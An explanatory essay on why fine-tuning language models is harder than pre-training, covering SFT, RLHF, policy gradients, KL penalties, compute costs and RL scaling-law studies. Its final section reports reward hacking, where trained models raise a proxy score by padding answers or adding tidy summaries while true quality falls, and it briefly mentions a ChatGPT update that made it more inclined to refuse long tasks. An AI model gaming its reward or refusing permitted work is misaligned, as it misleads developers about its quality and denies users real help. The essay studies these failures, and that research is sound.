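# Why fine-tuning large language models is harder than pre-training, and why learning after deployment remains unsolved

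## How language models are trained, and what "harder" means here

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The program picks each token by a calculation on the text before it, using billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights, which store what the model has learned.

Developers train language models in stages. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Any later training that changes the weights is fine-tuning, which many practitioners call post-training. It is meant to turn a text predictor into a model that answers questions, writes code or declines dangerous requests. The developer then usually freezes the weights and releases the model. Fine-tuning takes far less data than pre-training, but its results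 are harder to specify, predict and confine. Developers face the same difficulties, and some new ones, when they want a model to keep learning from its users.

### From predicting text to answering questions

Pre-training needs nobody to mark answers, because the text supplies them: at every position the real next token is already there. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, and training lowers a number, the loss, that is large when the real token got a small probability. The RLHF Book's *Definitions*, an appendix to an online textbook on fine-tuning, gives the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

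L(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights and xₜ for the token at position t. P is the probability the model gives that token, given all the tokens before it. Σ sums over the positions in a text, and E averages over the texts in the training set. With natural logarithms, a model that gives the real token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 at that position, and one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of 4.61. Each training step shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the average loss.

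Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text, and this is often different from answering a question. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example that the base version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, may follow "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", since such questions often appear on exams. The model may well have learned that the capital is Paris, but to get that answer, a user has to write the start of a sentence that the answer would finish. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* prompts a base model for the capital of the United States in this way.

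Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by continuing the same kind of training on different text. The developer collects questions paired with the answers it wants, puts them in a fixed format that marks the user's and model's turns, and trains the model to lower its next-token loss on them. "Paris" then becomes the likely continuation of the question, and the model also learns to answer questions outside the set. CSET lists three limits of SFT: good examples are expensive to write, the standard method has no way to train a model away from especially bad outputs, and a model that imitates people will imitate their mistakes.

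Training on human preferences avoids some of that. Suppose the model now sometimes replies "Paris" and sometimes replies with three paragraphs on the history of the Seine. An annotator picks the better reply, which is quicker than writing one from scratch. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an update to the language model's weights makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a cheaper variant, another language model compares the answers, following written instructions.

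For some tasks, a program can do the scoring, for example by giving 1 if the answer contains "Paris" and 0 if it doesn't. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the code editor company Cursor describes a more realistic task used to train its coding model. An AI agent deletes a feature from a working codebase, the model in training has to rebuild it, and the codebase's tests determine the reward. With either kind of scoring, choosing a reward that measures what the developer cares about is a problem in itself.

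The order of these stages is partly habit. Lambert's (2026) talk on the history of the field, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, starts with OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which went through SFT, a reward model and RL in that order. In 2025, DeepSeek made large-scale RL central to R1 and also trained a version with no SFT. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and merging them into one. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) questions the division into stages. It compares staged and unified training on puzzles, starting from the same pre-training. Unified training was more accurate at small and large compute budgets, while staged training gave some of the best results in between. Solving puzzles is very different from training a whole commercial model, so the result supports treating the stages as a convention but hardly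 justifies dropping them yet.

### The policy gradient, and why old data goes stale

SFT and pre-training share a loss. RL needs a different rule, because nobody has written down the right answer and all the developer has is a score. Researchers call the model in training a policy, with the symbol π, and the usual rule is the policy gradient. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post written with two colleagues at Cursor, gives it in this form, again with the notation slightly simplified:

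∇J(θ) = E[ ∇log π(a | s; θ) · R(s, a) ]

Here s is the situation (the prompt) and a is the action (the answer). π(a | s; θ) is the probability that the model with weights θ gives that answer to that prompt. R(s, a) is the reward for the answer, and J(θ) is the average reward. ∇ is the direction in which changing the weights increases a quantity fastest, and E is an average over prompts and the answers the model produces. For each answer, training finds the change to the weights that would make it more likely and applies that change in proportion to the reward.

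The derivation shows where the trouble with data comes from. For one prompt, the average reward is the sum, over all possible answers, of π times R. The weights affect only π, so the gradient is the sum of ∇π times R. By the chain rule, ∇π equals π times ∇log π, so the gradient is the average of R times ∇log π over answers drawn from π. The developer can therefore estimate the gradient from a few sampled answers, without going through every possible answer or knowing how the reward is computed.

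Suppose the model answers "Paris" 60% of the time and "Lyon" 40% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0. In practice, developers subtract a baseline such as the average reward, here 0.6. "Paris" then counts as +0.4 and becomes more likely, while "Lyon" counts as −0.6 and becomes less likely. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the answer makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. Noise matters because an RL run may get only one number for an entire answer, whereas pre-training has a correct token to compare with at every position. Cursor reports that attempts in its training can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

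Suppose the update works and the model now answers "Paris" 90% of the time. The stored answers are still 40% "Lyon" because they came from the previous version of the model, but the formula requires an average over the current model's answers. Data from the current version of the model is called on-policy, and data from anywhere else is off-policy. (The RLHF Book notes that some writers on preference training also count answers from a slightly earlier version of the same model as on-policy.) On-policy data is out of date after one training step, whereas a pre-training corpus can be stored for years and used to train many models.

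Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that made RLHF popular, partly corrects for this by multiplying each old answer's contribution by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. In the example, the ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, for "Paris" and 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, for "Lyon". Ratios far from 1 can produce destructively large updates, so PPO clips them to a narrow band, and an answer that has already moved past the edge in the intended direction contributes nothing further to the update. This allows a few extra training steps on each batch before the model has to generate new answers. If the reward depends on how real users react, as it does for Cursor's code suggestions, developers also have to deploy the new version to users first.

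### Measuring how far a model has moved

RL will take a model wherever the score is high, including places where the reward model scores badly written answers well. In RLHF developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before RL, the reference model, and subtract a penalty from the reward as the new model's outputs drift away from the copy's. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is:

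KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

In a simple example, the reference model Q gives a short answer half of the time and a long answer the other half, while the tuned model P gives the short one 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If P also gave each answer half of the time, the divergence would be 0. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.51, so the divergence depends on the order of the models and is not a true distance. Lambert corrected his own lectures, which had called it a distance.

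With the same numbers, if a short answer earns a reward of 1 and a long one 0, reward alone pushes the model towards always giving short answers. Subtracting the KL penalty at full weight moves the highest total to about 73% short answers, and a smaller weight makes that share higher. The choice of weight is a matter of judgement, and practice differs by the kind of reward. Lambert reports that many developers who train reasoning models on checkable rewards switch the penalty off.

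### What happens after release

A deployed model's weights are usually frozen. If a user writes that in her novel the capital of France is Lyon, the model will treat Lyon as the capital for the rest of the conversation, because it calculates each later token from an input that includes her sentence. Researchers call this in-context learning. It doesn't change the weights, so the model will answer Paris again in a new conversation without that sentence.

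Users get new weights when a provider releases a new model. Jain wrote in 2025 that most providers train on fixed datasets or on the work of paid labellers and release a new model every few months. He was describing Cursor as an exception, and Cursor now says it trains its Composer models on real user interactions and releases an improved version several times a day. Whether learning after deployment has to involve changing the weights is a separate question.

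### Cost is a separate matter

CSET's explainer says that fine-tuning typically uses far less computation than pre-training. This still holds for SFT. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the standard estimate of six operations per weight per token. By that estimate, a developer that pre-trains a model on ten trillion tokens and then makes two passes over 500 million tokens of examples would use one ten-thousandth as much computation for SFT as for pre-training.

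RL takes more computation per token than SFT. In addition to the ordinary computation of training, the paper counts a pass through the model to generate each answer and a pass through the reference model to score it. Each of these passes takes about two operations per weight per token, so RL takes roughly ten where SFT takes six, and each prompt needs a whole group of answers. RL also uses less of the chips' capacity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, assumes in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that pre-training and SFT run at 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed and RL at only 5 to 20%, because so much of RL is generating text.

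Only partial figures are available on how much compute developers use for RL. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports measurements from a full research pipeline, in which RL took about 1.4 million hours of chip time, or 17% of the total excluding offline data generation. That is a large amount, but well below pre-training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that post-training that model used more compute than pre-training its base model. For Composer 2.5, the company attributes 85% of the compute to "additional training and RL", but this includes continued pre-training of an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, so it is not a figure for RL alone.

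Most of the evidence about the largest developers is secondhand. Lambert's talk includes an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, taken from a news site, of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined compute. Between early 2024 and late 2026, the share for post-training and RL grows from 5% to 55%, while pre-training shrinks from 67% to 7%. The later quarters are projections. The trend matches Cursor's first-hand account, but the exact shares deserve little weight.

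So fine-tuning is no longer always the cheap part of training. Cost was never a good guide to difficulty, since a supervised fine-tuning run that costs almost nothing can still spoil a model.

### Four senses of "harder"

One sense of "harder" is that **the result is harder to predict** before a large run. Pre-training has scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that forecast the loss from the amount of compute and data. The question is how close forecasts for fine-tuning come to matching these.

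Another is **specifying the target**. In pre-training, the target is the next token in the text. In fine-tuning, somebody has to decide what a good answer is and express that as examples or a score. CSET points out that a few lines of code can determine who won a game of Go, but nobody can write code that checks whether a model followed instructions without producing anything harmful.

**Confining the effect** of an update is difficult because a model uses the same weights for every task. Changing how it talks about one subject may also change how it behaves on others. CSET mentions an update to ChatGPT in late 2023 that appeared to make it "lazier", or more inclined to refuse long tasks, which is very unlikely to have been intended.

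**Keeping what was known** is the problem of preserving a model's existing abilities and restraints during new training. CSET notes that further fine-tuning can undo earlier fine-tuning, sometimes by accident. Pre-training largely avoids this problem because it starts from random weights, which have no abilities or restraints to lose.

By some of these measures, pre-training is poorly understood too. OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of its base models, which is their average next-token loss on text held back from training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss falls a little more but says he does not know what they will be. The loss also leaves a lot unmeasured. On Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's graph, the base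 models behind GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, though they are almost three years apart, and nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that time came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

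## Predicting the result of a large training run from small ones

A developer can't afford to repeat its largest training run with different settings, so it has to choose the settings beforehand. In pre-training, it chooses them using scaling laws, which it fits to small models and extends to the size it wants. Since 2025, researchers have fitted similar formulas to RL on language models. These formulas predict how a stable run will continue, but so far only over a short range, and most reliably on the kind of problem the model is training on.

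### What the pre-training laws let a developer plan

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the next-token loss falls as a power law in the size of the model, the amount of data and the compute. For compute, the simplest power law is:

L(C) = a · C^(−b)

C is the compute, and a and b are constants that the researcher fits to small runs. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. If that factor is 0.9 and a small run ends with a loss of 3.0, runs with 10, 100 and 1,000 times the compute should end at about 2.70, 2.43 and 2.19. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, these points lie on a straight line, which is easy to extend.

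Besides the final loss, developers want to predict the best way to divide a budget between a bigger model and more data, and the best settings, such as the size of each training step (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*). The early scaling laws disagreed on how to divide the budget. Kaplan and colleagues advised increasing the size of the model faster than the amount of data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that the two should grow at the same pace and that many large models had been trained on too little text. Compute grows with the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a developer who followed Hoffmann's advice with 100 times the compute would train a model 10 times as large on 10 times as much text.

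*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lists the causes that later researchers found for this disagreement, including how each team counted a model's weights and how it raised the step size at the start of training. So even in pre-training, small technical choices could change the advice drawn from a fit. By 2024 a team at DeepSeek had fitted laws for the loss, the division of the budget and the settings, and had checked the forecasts against larger runs.

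These laws predict the average loss over all the tokens in a body of text, but a particular ability may depend on very few of those tokens and may improve at a different rate from the loss. For example, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will solve a problem that needs ten correct steps in a row about 11% of the time. At 90% per step it solves the problem 35% of the time, and at 95%, 60%. A modest improvement in per-step accuracy can therefore greatly increase the share of problems solved, and a developer can't tell from the average loss alone when that will happen.

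### A curve with a ceiling

In RL, the number to forecast is usually a reward. For a set of maths problems, it may be the pass rate, the share of the model's answers that are correct. A pass rate can't go above 1, so any formula that rises without limit must eventually fail. Zheng and colleagues give two more reasons why forecasting may be difficult. The training data in RL changes along with the model, and people design rewards by rule of thumb, so a reward need not rise smoothly as the model improves.

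Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, which levels off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after training with compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, since the denominator is 2 when C equals C_mid. B sets how steep the curve is.

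The curve fitted to their standard run, on a model with eight billion weights, had a ceiling of 0.61, a B of 1.92 and a C_mid of 2,542 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). On this curve, the model makes half of its gain by 2,542 GPU-hours, 79% by twice that and 97% by 16,000. If B were 1, doubling the compute from the midpoint would raise its share of the gain only from 50% to 67%.

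The researchers spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the study. Most runs trained the eight-billion-weight model on maths problems from a public set of about 53,000, with a program checking the final answers. They held out 1,000 of the problems. After every 100 training steps, the model answered each of these 16 times, and the average pass rate gave one point on the curve. They also trained Llama-4 Scout, a larger model from Meta, and did one run on maths and code together.

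A curve like this can show that a run that improves slowly at first is worth continuing. In one run, Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on answer length from about 14,000 tokens to about 32,000. The fitted ceiling rose from 0.61 to 0.645, but C_mid rose more than fourfold, to 11,272 GPU-hours. By the fitted values, at 4,000 GPU-hours the run with the shorter limit had made 70% of its eventual gain, and the run with the longer limit only 12%. A developer comparing pass rates at that point would have dropped the longer limit, despite its higher ceiling.

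### How far ahead the curve has worked

In the largest test, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and forecast the next 50,000. The actual pass rates stayed close to the forecast. For Llama-4 Scout, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and forecast up to 45,000, again with a close match. They also repeated a smaller run three times to see how much the fitted ceiling varied by chance, and settled on a margin of error of ±0.02.

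The forecast depended on the choice of formula. Khatri and colleagues also fitted the same long run with a power law with a ceiling, A − D/C^B, where D is another fitted constant. Fitted to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve everything. When they left out the data before 5,000 GPU-hours, the ceiling dropped to 0.74. The real curve levelled off near 0.65, and the sigmoid gave 0.645 in both cases. The two formulas become almost the same late in a run, so the power law gives the right ceiling only when there is little left to forecast.

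This is good evidence for the sigmoid, though the test was easier than the number of GPU-hours suggests. The large run had a fitted C_mid of about 10,900 GPU-hours and a B of 1.70. On that curve, the model had made 93% of its eventual gain when the forecast began and would reach 98% by the end. The pass rate therefore had at most three percentage points left to rise over the forecast period. For Scout, the same arithmetic leaves just under six points. The researchers showed that they could tell when a run was levelling off, which is useful to anyone funding such a run, but not that they could forecast the steep part of the curve from the flat part before it.

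Khatri and colleagues also use a different kind of small run from the pre-training laws, which forecast large models from small ones. They forecast the second half of a run from the first half, on the same model. Because they kept the step size constant after a short warm-up, the first half is the same as a complete run of half the length, but a developer who has finished it has already used half of the compute budget. Extrapolating by a factor of two or three is also a small step by industry standards. The same paper reports that OpenAI's RL compute grew more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

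Some runs fail before they get that far. The team's starting recipe (its algorithm and settings) became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and its version of DeepSeek's recipe did after about 6,000. The instability often came from answers that ran past the length limit. In the standard setup, once 10 to 15% of answers were cut off at the limit, performance usually fell and did not recover without intervention. A sigmoid can't represent this drop because it only rises towards its ceiling. Khatri and colleagues recommend watching the share of cut-off answers as a separate warning sign.

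### Forecasting a larger model from smaller ones

Tan and colleagues did forecast across model sizes. They used RL to train models from the Qwen2.5 family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 50,000 maths problems. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. The researchers tracked the failure rate L, which is 1 minus the pass rate, on 500 held-out problems, and fitted a power law:

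log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N)

N is the number of weights in the model. E(N) sets the height of the line, and k(N) sets how fast the failure rate falls as compute grows. Larger models had a higher k, but with diminishing returns, which the paper describes with a second formula:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

K_max is the upper limit of k, and N₀ is the number of weights at which k is half of K_max. The team fitted the constants on models of up to 32 billion weights, and their forecast of k for the 72-billion-weight model was close to the measured value. The same formulas fitted Llama 3 models with one billion to 70 billion weights.

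This is nearer to what developers do in pre-training, and some of the results would help with planning. The gain in k shrank beyond 32 billion weights, and for the same compute the 32-billion-weight model at first outperformed the 72-billion-weight one, because a smaller model completes more training steps. The team also found that developers can reuse problems. When the total amount of training was held fixed, going through a smaller set up to 25 times did no significant harm, but going through it 100 times led to overfitting, where the model does well on the problems it was trained on and worse on new ones.

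Under this power law, L falls to zero as compute grows, which would mean a perfect score, whereas Khatri and colleagues saw a pass rate level off near 0.65. Both can be right about their own data. Tan and colleagues say their straight lines describe the period of rapid improvement, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. Their law is therefore reasonable for predicting how quickly a larger model will improve at first, but poor for predicting where it will level off.

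### Why early results can't settle the choice of formula

A third formula, the log-linear law, adds a fixed amount to the score every time compute doubles:

R(C) = R₀ + B_lin · ln(C / C_ref)

B_lin is the fitted slope, and C_ref is the compute at which the formula gives R₀. Here R₀ is a fitted level and need not be the score before training. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Meta reported log-linear gains in training scores for Muse Spark. The log-linear law also has no ceiling, yet it can fit the same data as the sigmoid.

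To see why, take a sigmoid with R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.6, B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours. At the midpoint the score is 0.4. On a graph of the score against the natural logarithm of compute, the slope at that point is (A − R₀) × B / 4, which is 0.1. The straight line that touches the curve there is 0.4 + 0.1 · ln(C/10,000), and this is a log-linear law. The two give these scores:

| GPU-hours | Sigmoid | Log-linear |
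|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.333 | 0.331 |
| 10,000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 20,000 | 0.467 | 0.469 |
| 40,000 | 0.520 | 0.539 |
| 80,000 | 0.556 | 0.608 |
| 160,000 | 0.576 | 0.677 |

Between 5,000 and 20,000 GPU-hours the formulas never differ by more than 0.003. With 1,000 test problems and 16 answers to each, chance alone can shift a measured pass rate by about 0.004, so a developer with data from this range would have little hope of telling them apart. At 160,000 GPU-hours they differ by 0.10. Suppose the developer has reached 80,000 GPU-hours and is deciding whether to double the run. The sigmoid puts the gain from doing so at two percentage points and the log-linear law at seven. (Followed far enough, to about four million GPU-hours, the log-linear law gives a perfect score, and after that an impossible one.)

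Cheng and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why both formulas fit. They treat RL as shifting a model's probability towards the problem-solving strategies that work. They prove that over a narrow range of that probability, the score stays close to both a sigmoid and a log-linear law. The proof assumes, among other strong simplifications, that the model trains on a single problem and that what it learns there helps on every test question. But the result agrees with the arithmetic above, and it means that a very good fit over a short range is weak evidence for either law.

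They also compared the laws on real runs. They trained a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights on 48,000 maths problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Both laws fitted the first 200 training steps almost perfectly. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. After step 200, the model trained only on maths followed the log-linear law more closely than the other law. The average score of the model trained on maths and code levelled off, and the log-linear law increasingly overestimated it. Adding about a tenth more problems, all on coding, changed which law gave the better forecast, and nothing in the first 200 steps had shown which law that would be.

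Unlike Khatri and colleagues, this team tested its forecasts on public benchmarks as well as on problems like those in training. The forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute used to fit them, both on maths benchmarks and on the average across benchmarks. They were less reliable on coding and planning, and scores on single benchmarks varied more than the average did.

### What the curves leave out

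Khatri and colleagues fairly describe their method as bringing RL "closer to the predictability long achieved in pre-training". If a recipe stays stable, a developer can now use part of a run to estimate roughly how well the model will do on more problems of the same kind. This is a real advance over running the whole job to find out, but the predictions have a shorter range than those of the pre-training laws and cover less.

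The curve can't predict the ceiling of a recipe that nobody has tried. Researchers get A, B and C_mid by fitting the curve to a run, and changing the recipe can change all three. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by doing the calculations in the model's last layer at higher numerical precision. They had to do the run to discover this effect of rounding error, because they couldn't have predicted it from the formula. Developers still choose most parts of a recipe this way. Each fit also applies to only one model and one set of training data. Scout's fitted ceiling was 0.71, and the team says that finding a law that would have predicted it is future work.

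A forecast for one task also does not reliably carry over to others. Khatri and colleagues found that scores on a separate maths competition rose along with the held-out pass rate. But in their runs with smaller batches (fewer problems per training step), scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while the held-out pass rate was still rising, which a developer watching only the fitted curve would have missed. Tan and colleagues found that training on maths slightly improved performance in coding and science but made larger models worse at logic puzzles.

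The direction of these side effects can depend on the model. Cheng and colleagues trained a Gemma model from Google on the same 48,000 maths problems as the Qwen model, and both improved on most maths benchmarks. On a planning benchmark, Qwen's score rose by 12 points and Gemma's fell by 4. On a test of using software tools, Qwen's score fell by 8 points and Gemma's rose by 9. A law fitted only to maths scores cannot predict these changes.

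Even on the chosen task, whether RL improves a model can depend on how the developer measures success. Qwen solved about 16% of the problems in a 2024 maths competition at the first attempt before RL, and about 33% afterwards. But the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90% to 83%. The drop is only two problems out of thirty, but results on a larger set of 500 problems moved in the same directions. A curve of first-attempt accuracy would show steady progress, but would mislead a developer who plans to generate many answers and keep the best.

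Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind came much closer to matching the pre-training laws, but with agents trained to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, instead of language models. They fitted laws for performance, model size and training settings, then tested the performance forecasts at 10 and 100 times the largest compute used in the fit. The games' own scores extrapolated badly, so they had to use Elo ratings instead, the system that ranks chess players by who beats whom. One agent beat another if it scored higher on the same version of a level. The forecast win rates were off by about 6 percentage points at 10 times the compute and 11 at 100 times.

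Craftax also produced an exception to the usual pattern, in which more compute favours a larger model. Over one stretch of the budget, a smaller model overtook the larger one before falling behind again. According to the researchers, the agents first learned to fight enemies, then gave up fighting as they learned to enter a dungeon, which earned more reward. Swapping one skill for another takes less capacity than adding one, so the smaller model, which got more practice for the same compute, had the advantage. The researchers conclude that there may be no single law that holds for every task, since this pattern came from the rules of this game.

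Another drawback of the Elo ratings is that they show which of two agents is better, but not whether either is good at the task. A developer training a language model needs to know whether the model is good, and a smooth curve is only as useful as the score it plots. All three studies of language models used problems whose answers a program can check. When the score comes from a reward model instead, it can keep rising after the answers have started to get worse.

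## Choosing the signal to train on

Developers fine-tuning a model can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they train it on a substitute, such as a reward model's score or a test result. With enough training, the score can rise without the answers getting better. Checking answers with a program removes much of this problem in maths and coding, but models still learn to pass the check without doing the task, and nobody has a program that checks for honesty or good judgement.

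### Who decides what a good answer is

Suppose a user asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. If this question appears in the pre-training data, the target is whatever reply follows it, good or bad. In fine-tuning, the developer has to decide whether the model should answer at once or first ask which tablets she takes, and how strongly it should warn her. The developer then has to turn these decisions into example answers, or into instructions for whoever grades the model's own answers. The developer also has to decide how many medical questions to include, compared with coding or maths problems.

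Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs SSI, described this difference in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview from November 2025. He said that in pre-training, the answer to what data to use was "everything". This exaggerates a little, since developers filter their text and choose how much of each kind to include. But the text covers much of what people do and think, and nobody has to plan it as a lesson.

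RL needs environments, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the model's attempts and any tools the model may use. Sutskever said there are "so many degrees of freedom" in designing them, and that from what he hears, every company has teams that just produce new ones. He suspects that developers, wanting their model to look good at release, inadvertently take ideas for environments from the tests it will be judged on. For example, a team that wants a high score on a coding benchmark may build environments that resemble it.

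Sutskever compares the resulting model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. That student wins contests, but probably has a worse career than a talented student who practised for 100. This could explain why a model that does well on hard tests may introduce a second bug when asked to fix the first, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. Sutskever presented this as one possible explanation and had no data for it.

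### Measuring quality behind the score

A proxy reward is a score, such as a reward model's, that stands in for what the developer wants. Over-optimization happens when training raises the proxy reward while true quality falls. It is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way its designers did not intend.

Studying over-optimization requires some measure of true quality throughout training, and paying people to judge enough answers would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a reward model as the truth. This "gold" model had six billion weights and had been built by OpenAI for InstructGPT. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models on these choices to serve as proxies, with three million to three billion weights. They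 then trained a language model with RL on a proxy's score alone, and used the gold model to check whether the answers were really improving.

The gold score rose, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For RL, the team fitted this formula:

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the average gold score, on a scale where the starting model's average is 0 and the standard deviation of gold scores is 1. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model. α and β are fitted constants: a higher α makes quality rise faster, and a higher β makes over-optimization set in sooner. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, which are values chosen only for illustration, the formula gives:

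| Distance d | KL divergence | True reward R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 81 | −0.89 |

The slope of the curve is α − β − β ln d. It is zero when ln d = α/β − 1, which here is 1, so true reward peaks at a d of about 2.7. It returns to zero when ln d = α/β, at a d of about 7.4. At that point the model is no better than before RL, and with more training it gets worse. A developer watching only the proxy would miss all of this, because the proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d. (The formula can't be right at the very start of training, where it gives an infinite slope.)

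Larger proxies had a lower β, while α hardly changed. In the example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 2.7 to 4.5 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Training a larger language model against the same proxy hardly moved the peak.

A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. The penalty can therefore limit how far a model drifts, but the developer still has to work out what the limit should be.

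The team also tested best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, with no further training. One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, the proxy picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

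So the gold model can also prefer a wrong answer to the right one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. With human annotators, that gap would add to the one the experiment measured.

### Why an imperfect score can do harm

Errors in a proxy don't always make training harmful. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus random noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that the proxy scores 2 points above average will then be, on average, 1 point above average in true quality. The developer gets half the improvement it expected, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an even simpler example, in which a proxy scores every answer too high by the same amount and still ranks them all correctly.

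The fall in the gold score must therefore have another cause. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike anything in the proxy's training data. If the longer answers in that data were usually better, the proxy may learn to favour length. RL then trains the model to write answers much longer than any in the data, past the point where extra words help. Errors like this do harm because the model can easily produce more of what the proxy favours.

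### What later experiments confirm and revise

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and similar methods train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three such methods on summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 judging the results. Quality again rose and then fell. When the method allowed the model to drift far from its starting point, quality peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao's formula fitted these results well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

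The same pattern appears with a newer kind of grader. For tasks with no single right answer, developers often write a rubric, or list of criteria, and have another language model judge which criteria an answer meets. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way on medical questions, using a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score on the same answers rose to 72%. In a second experiment, on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. In the paper's example of how this can happen, a model opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary and so meets the criterion "well-organized" whatever the answer contains.

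*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, measured accuracy against known answers, so its results don't depend on a stronger judge being right. After RL on a proxy, accuracy on 320 held-out questions was 43 percentage points lower. The answers were 86 words longer on average, with more citations and more legal jargon.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for how much the number of comparisons matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In simplified form, the best possible gain in true reward is proportional to:

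√min(ln M, K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K is how far the developer lets the model move, measured by KL divergence. Once K passes ln M, the comparisons contain too little information to guide the model, and it may start to exploit the proxy's mistakes. Collecting more comparisons raises this limit slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises ln M from 6.4 to 12.6, so on this formula 500 times as much data increases the possible gain by only about 40%.

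In their experiments, the best gold score followed this pattern closely as M grew over that range. But a reward model with 70 billion weights supplied the labels, and the team only selected or reweighted existing answers. They list using labels from people and training a language model on the proxy as next steps.

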